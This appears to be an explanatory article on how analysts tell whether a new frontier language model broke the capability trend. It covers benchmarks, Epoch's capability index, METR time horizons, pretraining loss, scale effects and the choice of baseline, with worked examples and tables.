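# How to Tell Whether a New Frontier Language Model Broke the Trend

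## What counts as a break in the trend

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability of any model released by its date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new ones several times a year, and each is usually somewhat better than the last. Occasionally one seems so much better that people call it a leap. An analyst can partly test that claim by fitting a curve to earlier models' scores and other measurements, extending it to the new model's release date (or to the amount of computing that went into the model), and measuring how far the new model lands from the curve. The extended curve is the trend line. A model that lands on the line can still be remarkable, because the line is steep.

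### How developers build and measure a language model

Work on a language model starts with pretraining, which produces the base model. The developer collects a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model is essentially a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given the true next tokens a higher probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of the seemingly varied techniques in modern AI are ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

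Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a held-out text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss is better, but a model that picks the right token more often can still have a higher loss if it gives the right token almost no probability whenever it errs. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

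After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning and other training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a simple program that checks the answer) scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which they learn to do largely through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not depend on any of this, so a company can make its product much better while its loss barely changes. OpenAI seems to have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the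 company's record as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute measures what went into training, and is only an indirect measure of how capable the resulting model is.

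A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score many models. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. Partly for this reason, analysts also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

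### Jump, change of slope and scatter

Suppose that a new model comes out every six months and that the first five, A to E, score 97, 108, 112, 114 and 119 on some index. The gains are uneven (11, 4, 2 and 5 points), but the best-fitting straight line through the scores rises five points per release, from 100 for A to 120 for E. Extending the line by one release gives 125 for model F, but model F scores 133.

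The eight extra points might be ordinary scatter around an unchanged trend line. A model can land above or below the line because, for example, a test happens to suit it, or because its company held it back for three months after finishing it, which puts it three months too far to the right on the chart. The extra points might also be a jump, which is a one-off rise in level after which the old rate resumes. Or they could be the first sign of a change of slope, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. "Trend break" covers a jump, a change of slope, or both at once. Here is how the next two releases, G and H, would look in each case.

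| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend line | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 |
| Scatter | 97 | 108 | 112 | 114 | 119 | 133 | 131 | 134 |
| Jump | 97 | 108 | 112 | 114 | 119 | 133 | 138 | 143 |
| Change of slope | 97 | 108 | 112 | 114 | 119 | 133 | 146 | 159 |

The data up to and including F are the same in all three stories. F's deviation could be scatter, even though F looks like an outlier. The 95% prediction interval for F, the range where it should fall with 95% probability if the trend holds, is 112 to 138 by the standard formula. The interval is wide because five slightly scattered points don't determine a line precisely, and extending the line magnifies the error.

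Statisticians in public health meet the same problem when they ask whether a new law changed a rate of illness, and their notation shows exactly where the ambiguity sits. They call the method interrupted time series analysis. In the form used in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, the outcome *Y* at time *t* is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃(*t* − *T*)*D* + ε

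where *T* is the date of the interruption and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after it. The first two terms are the old line, β₂ is the jump, β₃ is the change of slope and ε is the scatter. Put the interruption at model E's date and count time in releases. For model F, *t* − *T* is 1, so F's eight surplus points equal β₂ + β₃ + ε, one equation in three unknowns. A jump of 8 fits, and so does a slope that goes from 5 to 13, and so does 4 of each. Model G would help a lot, since a pure jump implies 138 and a pure change of slope implies 146. But two new points are just enough to solve for β₂ and β₃ if there is no scatter at all, and they leave nothing over with which to estimate the scatter.

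Breaks in a trend are usually easier to identify in public health than in frontier models. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) analyses Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places using 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events and a start date fixed by law. Researchers studying frontier models have only a handful of releases and have to guess when the break occurred. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card (the safety and capability document that accompanies a model), Anthropic reports a slope change but says it doesn't know whether the new trend will continue with future models.

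### Whose expectations a release upsets

People also call a release "surprising" when it surprises the public, surprises forecasters, or departs from a fitted trend, and none of these guarantees the others.

A new model can be much better than an earlier one without breaking the trend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks 36 times as long as GPT-3 could, and that GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could. Both gains were consistent with the longer-term trend. Most people compare a new model with the one they last used, which may be a year or more old, and companies' launch language does little to temper their reactions. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) is a typical headline, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

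Forecasters can be wrong in a more definite way, but whether a result surprises them is a separate question from whether it breaks the trend. Someone who expected progress to stall and predicted 118 for model F would have been surprised by 125, even though that score is exactly on the line. Someone who knew that F's developer had used ten times the usual compute might have predicted 133, and so would not have been surprised by a real departure from the trend. A forecast of one measure also may not carry over to what people care about. When OpenAI published its loss record, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A model could match a forecaster's loss curve exactly and still do things the forecaster never imagined.

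Departure from a fitted trend is the easiest of the three to check. It is close to what the research project AI Impacts looked for in its study of historical technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Few people may be able to see such a departure when it happens. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI didn't publish the figures until November. Until then, people outside the company could try its new models but had no loss curve that showed the change.

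Arguments about leaps in language models keep returning to seven releases:

- **GPT-2** (February 2019), OpenAI's text generator, whose full version the company held back for about nine months.
- **GPT-3** (May 2020), its much larger successor, which outside developers could soon use through an online interface.
- **GPT-4** (March 2023), the next full number in OpenAI's series.
- **o1** (September 2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model, which appeared as a preview.
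- **GPT-5** (August 2025), which put quick answers and long reasoning into one product.
- **Claude Mythos** (April 2026), which Anthropic (2026) announced as a preview alongside a project to secure critical software.
- **GPT-6 Astra** (September 2026), which OpenAI opened first to a limited set of organisations.

### What rests on the answer

The invented series shows how much a forecast can depend on how one point is read. Suppose something important happens at a score of 160. If F was scatter, the old line still holds and models reach that score three and a half years after F's release. If F was a jump, they reach it after about two years and eight months, and if the slope changed, after little more than one year. A planner who mistook a change of slope for scatter would therefore lose about two and a half years of warning, and one who made the opposite error would raise a false alarm.

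Real forecasts use extrapolation in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, compares developments since its previous edition with the trajectories described in that edition and finds them largely consistent.

AI companies have begun to use slopes directly in safety planning. Anthropic treats it as a serious threshold if AI starts to drive two years of progress in one. From Mythos Preview onward, it fits a two-piece line to its own version of the ECI and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the break. A ratio that can fall on either side of two is a poor basis for a safety decision. Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's extensive daily use of the model, which did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.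 It also gave four reasons for not attributing the steeper slope to AI, one of which was that human researchers had produced the gains it could identify.

There are also proposals to pace AI development by slowing it or holding it at agreed points. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary (Fortune, 2026). In a later post, Pachocki suggested one possible tool. Developers would adopt common limits, defined by perplexity and other metrics, and would stay below each one until they had met a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring their models' behavior. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and flags that range as a concern.

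How soon models reach any such limit depends heavily on which slope is right. Cotra and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after it. A drop of 0.05 would take two years and three months at the older rate but less than four months at the newer one, which is hardly enough time to negotiate an agreement, let alone develop a better monitoring method. If the early 2026 figures turn out to be a one-time jump and the old rate resumes, the longer estimate will be more accurate.

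A shared limit also needs a measure that means the same thing at every company, and loss per token doesn't yet. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day of the proposal. Comparing the companies' losses directly would therefore make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish other figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute.

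## Choosing what to measure: benchmarks, combined indexes, time horizons and loss

Each measure of AI ability covers a limited range and depends on conventions. The limits and the conventions can each put a bend in a trend line even when the models improved steadily. The meaning of several measures, including loss per token, also shifts between companies or over time. So before fitting a line, an analyst needs to know where the numbers come from.

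### Single benchmarks have short lives

A benchmark separates models only within a band of ability. Above the band the benchmark is saturated, and below it every model scores about what guessing would earn, which is often well above zero. With four-option multiple-choice questions, random guessing earns 25%, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out. The ceiling can be well below 100%, because some questions contain errors. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 60% on that Tier 4. Epoch AI stretches such scores back to a range of 0 to 1:

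corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

Correcting for guessing turns a raw 40% on a four-option test into 20%. The correction doesn't help when a model is stuck at the bottom or top of the scale, and frontier models now move from one to the other quickly. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments with no instructions or goals. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scored 1.5% on it. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 took the lead on July 24 with 30.2%. In September, about four months after Opus 4.8's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

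The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of results. The choice of rows matters a great deal.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
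| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra made a very large jump on ARC-AGI-3. But on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, it was level with OpenAI's July model and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Whether the release looks like a break in the trend therefore depends on which measure you choose.

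The saturated rows also hide how far a model has advanced. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it reached the top of the range the benchmark can measure, but hardly anything about how far beyond it got. Four of the five FrontierMath Tier 4 scores in the announcement are exactly what a set of 41 problems would give, so Astra probably missed only one. If so, no later model can beat it there by more than one problem. OpenAI also ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings changed in the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI says the changes don't target the benchmark, but some of the gap over earlier models could still come from them.

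A high score may also mean less than it seems to. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in software projects, and automatic tests check the results. According to a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, about half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single wrong step makes it fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. Raising *p* from 95% to 99% therefore raises the success rate from about 8% to about 61%.

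Now let the error rate per step halve with every release, which is about as steady as progress can be.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| Whole task right | 0.5% | 8% | 28% | 53% | 73% | 86% |

The gains in the bottom row are 7, 21, 25, 20 and 12 points, so someone who saw only that row would report that progress sped up and then slowed down. The exact figures mean little, because real steps are not independent and models can notice and repair their mistakes. But any score that gives credit only for complete success will distort steady progress in this way.

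The same arithmetic underlies a dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper collects many tasks on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the steepness often came from the researchers' choice of score. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

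Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the arithmetic of models in the GPT-3 family by counting how many tokens separated each answer from the right one, and the sudden rise became gradual. With more test questions, small models that had appeared to score zero did better than chance. The team also deliberately produced "emergence" in image-processing networks by picking a harsh enough score.

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, objected that the harsh score is often the one people care about, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when they used finely graded scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed why multiple-choice results are hard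 to forecast. The probability that a model gives to the correct option improves smoothly, but its accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options, which change less predictably.

The 2023 paper therefore removed one kind of evidence for sudden change but did not show that sudden changes never happen. If an all-or-nothing score jumps, it makes sense to check a score that gives partial credit. A break that appears in both deserves more attention than one that appears only in the all-or-nothing score.

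Pretraining loss is the most finely graded measure available, because it changes with every small improvement in prediction. But a model may gain an ability when its loss falls below some threshold, even if the decline is smooth.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

No benchmark is useful for the whole history of language models, and few models have results on the same ones. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α (testers call it discrimination). The expected score is

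score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability can therefore produce a larger jump in score on a steeper benchmark, which also saturates sooner.

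Turning the formula around gives the capability that a score implies:

*C* = *D* + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

So a score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150. Under the inverted formula, going from 50% to 51% on ARC-AGI raises the estimate by about 0.2 ECI points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by about 3.4. Near the ceiling, one faulty question can therefore move the estimate as much as a real improvement would.

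Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. Suppose model A has results on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has results on benchmarks 2 and 3. Benchmark 2 links the two models, and B's result on benchmark 3 helps place that benchmark on the same scale, so that it can be used to rate other models. With 59 benchmarks and 264 models, there are many such links. The calculation uses only scores, not release dates, companies or compute. When a model has several results on one benchmark because testers tried different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest.

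The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's error bar shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a value on its own is meaningless and that old models' values may shift as new results come in. An analyst should therefore note the date of the data and never mix values from two downloads.

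Early models have the least certain scores. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The interval for LLaMA-65B, which Meta released a few weeks before GPT-4, runs from 101.7 to 114.1. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has an ECI of 156.5, with an interval from 154.6 to 158.4, less than half as wide as GPT-4's. GPT-4's interval covers about a year and a half of progress at the rate Epoch AI finds for models of its kind. Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse, so the standard index can't show how far GPT-4 rose above its predecessors.

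Using more benchmarks would not solve every problem. Companies can publish only their best results. Epoch AI counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Companies can also train their models towards well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

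A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

METR builds the estimate from about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success test that a computer can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For other tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

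P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty. On this curve, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, roughly a tenth as long, which implies a β of about 0.6.

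*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, gives reasons not to read too much into any single figure. The horizons apply to tidy, self-contained tasks that a newly hired contractor could do. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking. They are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, or nearly two years of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

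The intervals around time-horizon estimates widen when few tasks are long enough to test a model. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview take a person 16 hours or more. METR put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and now warns that its older task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

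Modelling choices matter most for the models nearest the limit. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, which was then the longest of any model.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
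| Use only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and corrected human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd, since a strictly better record produced a lower score. The fitted curve implies that a model almost never fails a task far shorter than its horizon, but real models sometimes do. A few such failures make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length, especially when there are hardly any long tasks to constrain the fit. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had a similar effect. An extra term in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

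The correction for human times depends on how much people's completion times vary. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Some of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than they appear, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR considers this correction very uncertain and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis.

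The long-run trend in time horizons is much more robust than the estimates for individual models. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, but the long-run doubling time stayed exactly the same (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how human task times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is robust because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or more than 13 doublings, so an error of one doubling barely changes the slope.

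A test for a recent break lacks this protection because it depends on a short stretch at the end of the trend line. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, they could create a false acceleration or hide a real one in that stretch.

### Faster on which scale?

All of these measures share a deeper problem, which is that ability has no natural unit. Suppose that the time horizon doubles with every release: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. In hours, each gain is twice the last, so progress is accelerating, but on a logarithmic scale every gain is the same, so progress is steady. Both descriptions fit the data. Taking hours literally as ability also gives strange results, because the step from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours, to Opus 4.6, with one of about twelve,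 would have added more ability than the entire previous history of AI.

Epoch AI treats the ECI's scale as linear, so a ten-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on it. This makes the ECI look safer, but the spacing comes from the logistic formula. A different curve would rank the models in much the same order with different gaps between them.

The objection can be made exact. Let *y* be a model series' score on one scale and let *f* be any smooth, increasing function, so that *f*(*y*) ranks the models identically. By the chain rule, the acceleration on the new scale is

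*f*″(*y*) × (*y*′)² + *f*′(*y*) × *y*″

If *y* rises in a straight line, *y*″ is zero and the second term vanishes. Whether progress then appears to speed up or slow down depends only on *f*, the analyst's choice of scale. The claim that "AI progress is accelerating" is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

Sharp breaks survive a change of scale better than gentle curvature does, which is a good reason to care more about them. The slope on the new scale is *f*′(*y*) × *y*′. If *y*′ suddenly doubles on some date, *f*′(*y*) is the same just before and just after it, so the slope doubles on every smooth scale. A jump also remains a jump, although its size changes. In practice, though, new models arrive weeks or months apart, so nobody observes the moments just before and after a break.

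The time-horizon scale itself may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steadily improving models would therefore appear to progress quickly up to about 30 minutes and then slow down.

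The ranking of models doesn't depend on how a scale spaces its scores. If a new model beats every earlier one on nearly every test, it is the best so far on any reasonable scale. Agreement across measures also helps, if the measures are separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, all except WeirdML. But METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, and the three measures that agree concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train hardest. A shift in what the benchmarks test could move all three together.

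Gaps between models on any benchmark can be expressed in time. If a model released in September matches the best model of the previous January, it is eight months behind the frontier, and stretching the score axis doesn't change that. For a model that beats all earlier ones, saying how early it arrived requires guessing when the old trend would have reached its score. That guess depends on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

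## Choosing the baseline: which earlier models, which dates and whose expectations

After choosing a measure and a scale, an analyst still has to choose which earlier models to include in the trend, which date to use for each and what shape of curve to fit. Different choices can make the same model look like a leap, an ordinary step or a disappointment. In August 2025, people described OpenAI's GPT-5 in all three ways.

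### Which earlier models to include

Using every model that has a score is the simplest rule, but it gives a poor baseline for a frontier model because most releases are small, cheap or some way behind the best. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5 scores seven points higher on the ECI than the average of the 15 other models released between July and September 2025, which is 143.0. Almost any company's best model would look like a leap against that average.

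Analysts at Epoch AI and METR therefore usually keep only models that were state of the art on release, meaning that each scored higher than every model before it. The resulting line follows the top of the field, but it leaves out strong models released soon after a better one. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 161.6 in July 2026 and is excluded because Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. Luck also affects this line more than it would affect a fit to all models, because a measurement error of one point in either direction can decide whether a model sets a record and stays in the data.

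The analyst also has to decide whether to compare a model with all earlier models or only with those of the same kind. Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is the last record on the non-reasoning line, at 137.6. It would not appear on a single line for all models, because o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. The forecaster Peter Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* (2025) that many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment because it didn't beat the best models available, which was never its purpose.

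Using only numbered generations, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, leaves few points, and their spacing depends on how companies name their products. One name can also cover quite different models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 121.9, more than four points below the March version. Including every variant, however, gives a company several chances to set a record on the same day. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the standard version scored 158.7 and the Pro version 161.7, so only the Pro version set a record. Comparing Pro with Pro or standard with standard is fine, but a trend line that switches from one to the other partway will bend because of the switch.

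A trend line can cover the whole industry or a single company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025, a clear step up of three points from Anthropic's previous best. But it was three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, so it isn't in the industry's series of record scores. An industry line is the better baseline for judging how capable AI has become. A company's own line has fewer points, but it is better for judging whether something changed inside that company. This distinction matters in the dispute over Claude Mythos.

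### Dates, starting points and curves

Most charts place a model at its release date, because companies rarely say when training ended. OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Its ECI is 147.1. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is at 141.1 in the week of the demonstration and 145.7 in the week of the release. The model is six points above the line and outside the 90% prediction interval, whose upper limit was 144.3, if it is dated to the demonstration, but 1.4 points above the line and well inside the interval if it is dated to the release. This comparison assumes that the December version was as good as the April one, because the data have only one score for both.

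If the delay between training and release changes over time, plotting models by release date distorts the slope of the trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) points out that ChatGPT launched on technology that was nearly a year old, while after GPT-4 companies began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. Suppose a company finishes three models six months apart and releases them after delays of nine, six and three months. The releases are then three months apart, and progress looks twice as fast as it was. Using training dates avoids this but requires inside information. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress was higher than Anthropic's own figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

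The starting point matters a lot when there are few early models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index back to December 2021, with a warning about the quality of the oldest scores, and finds progress of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4 instead and finds 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

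GPT-4 has an unusually strong influence on that first slope because it sits alone at the left end of the line, almost a year before the next record. The ten records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 give a rate of 6.4 points a year. If the fit starts one record later, with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the rate is 10.8. If it starts one model earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B, at 109.7, the rate is 9.8. Epoch AI starts with GPT-4 because it judges GPT-4 to be the first frontier model in the data. That is a sensible reason to exclude LLaMA, but it doesn't settle whether a 2025 model should be compared with progress since 2023 or with progress over the previous year. The reasoning models' rate is more than twice the old rate if the baseline starts in 2023, and about a third higher if it covers only the previous year.

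The last choice is the shape of the trend line. Suppose four releases score 100, 102, 106 and 112. The best straight line puts the next release at 115, and a quadratic curve through the same points puts it at 120. A model that scores 120 is then five points above the straight line but exactly on the curve. Epoch AI tried eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a definite date. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of its four measures, but several curves that bend upward also did well. An analyst who fits one of those curves has built a speed-up into the baseline, so continued fast progress will look normal.

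### Why frequent releases can look like faster progress

To check how much such choices matter, Epoch AI prepared the data for each of its measures in four ways:

- state of the art on release, with one point for each record-setting model
- named releases, with one point for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- daily maximum, with one point for each day, equal to the best score of any model released by then
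- daily interpolation, with one point for each day on a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

The slope of the daily maximum depends on how often companies release models, even though the daily maximum seems the most natural picture of what people can use. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves by one point a month, and companies release a new model every twelve months for two years, then every month. During the first two years, the daily maximum rises in two big steps and averages six points below the best internal model. After the switch, the average gap is only half a point.

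A straight line fitted through the staircase rises 0.75 points a month in the first period and almost exactly one point a month in the second, so progress appears to have sped up by a third even though the models improved at the same rate throughout. Daily interpolation removes the problem, because the line between two yearly releases also climbs one point a month.

This is close to what happened. GPT-4 held the highest ECI for 352 days, and the non-reasoning models set nine records in the following year. But an interpolated value for today depends on the next record, so nobody can calculate it until that model comes out. Interpolation also turns a dozen releases into hundreds of daily points, which makes the data look far more plentiful than they are.

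Frequent releases also raise the record score by chance, and interpolation doesn't remove this effect. Each ECI score has random error, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for a recent model such as GPT-5.4. If ten equally good models are released instead of two, the best measured score will be about 1.1 points higher on average, because there are more chances for a large upward error. The real effect is probably smaller, since models are not equally good and their errors are partly shared.

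Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions of its data, so the timing of model releases probably doesn't explain the speed-up it found. However, all four versions use the same benchmark scores.

### GPT-5 against several baselines

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its ECI is 150.0 by definition. The table compares GPT-5 with two earlier models and Epoch AI's two trend lines.

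| Baseline | ECI of the baseline | GPT-5's difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | +23.8 |
| Non-reasoning line, extended to August 2025 | 138.4 | +11.6 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 147.5 | +2.5 |
| Reasoning line on the day of release | 150.1 | −0.1 |

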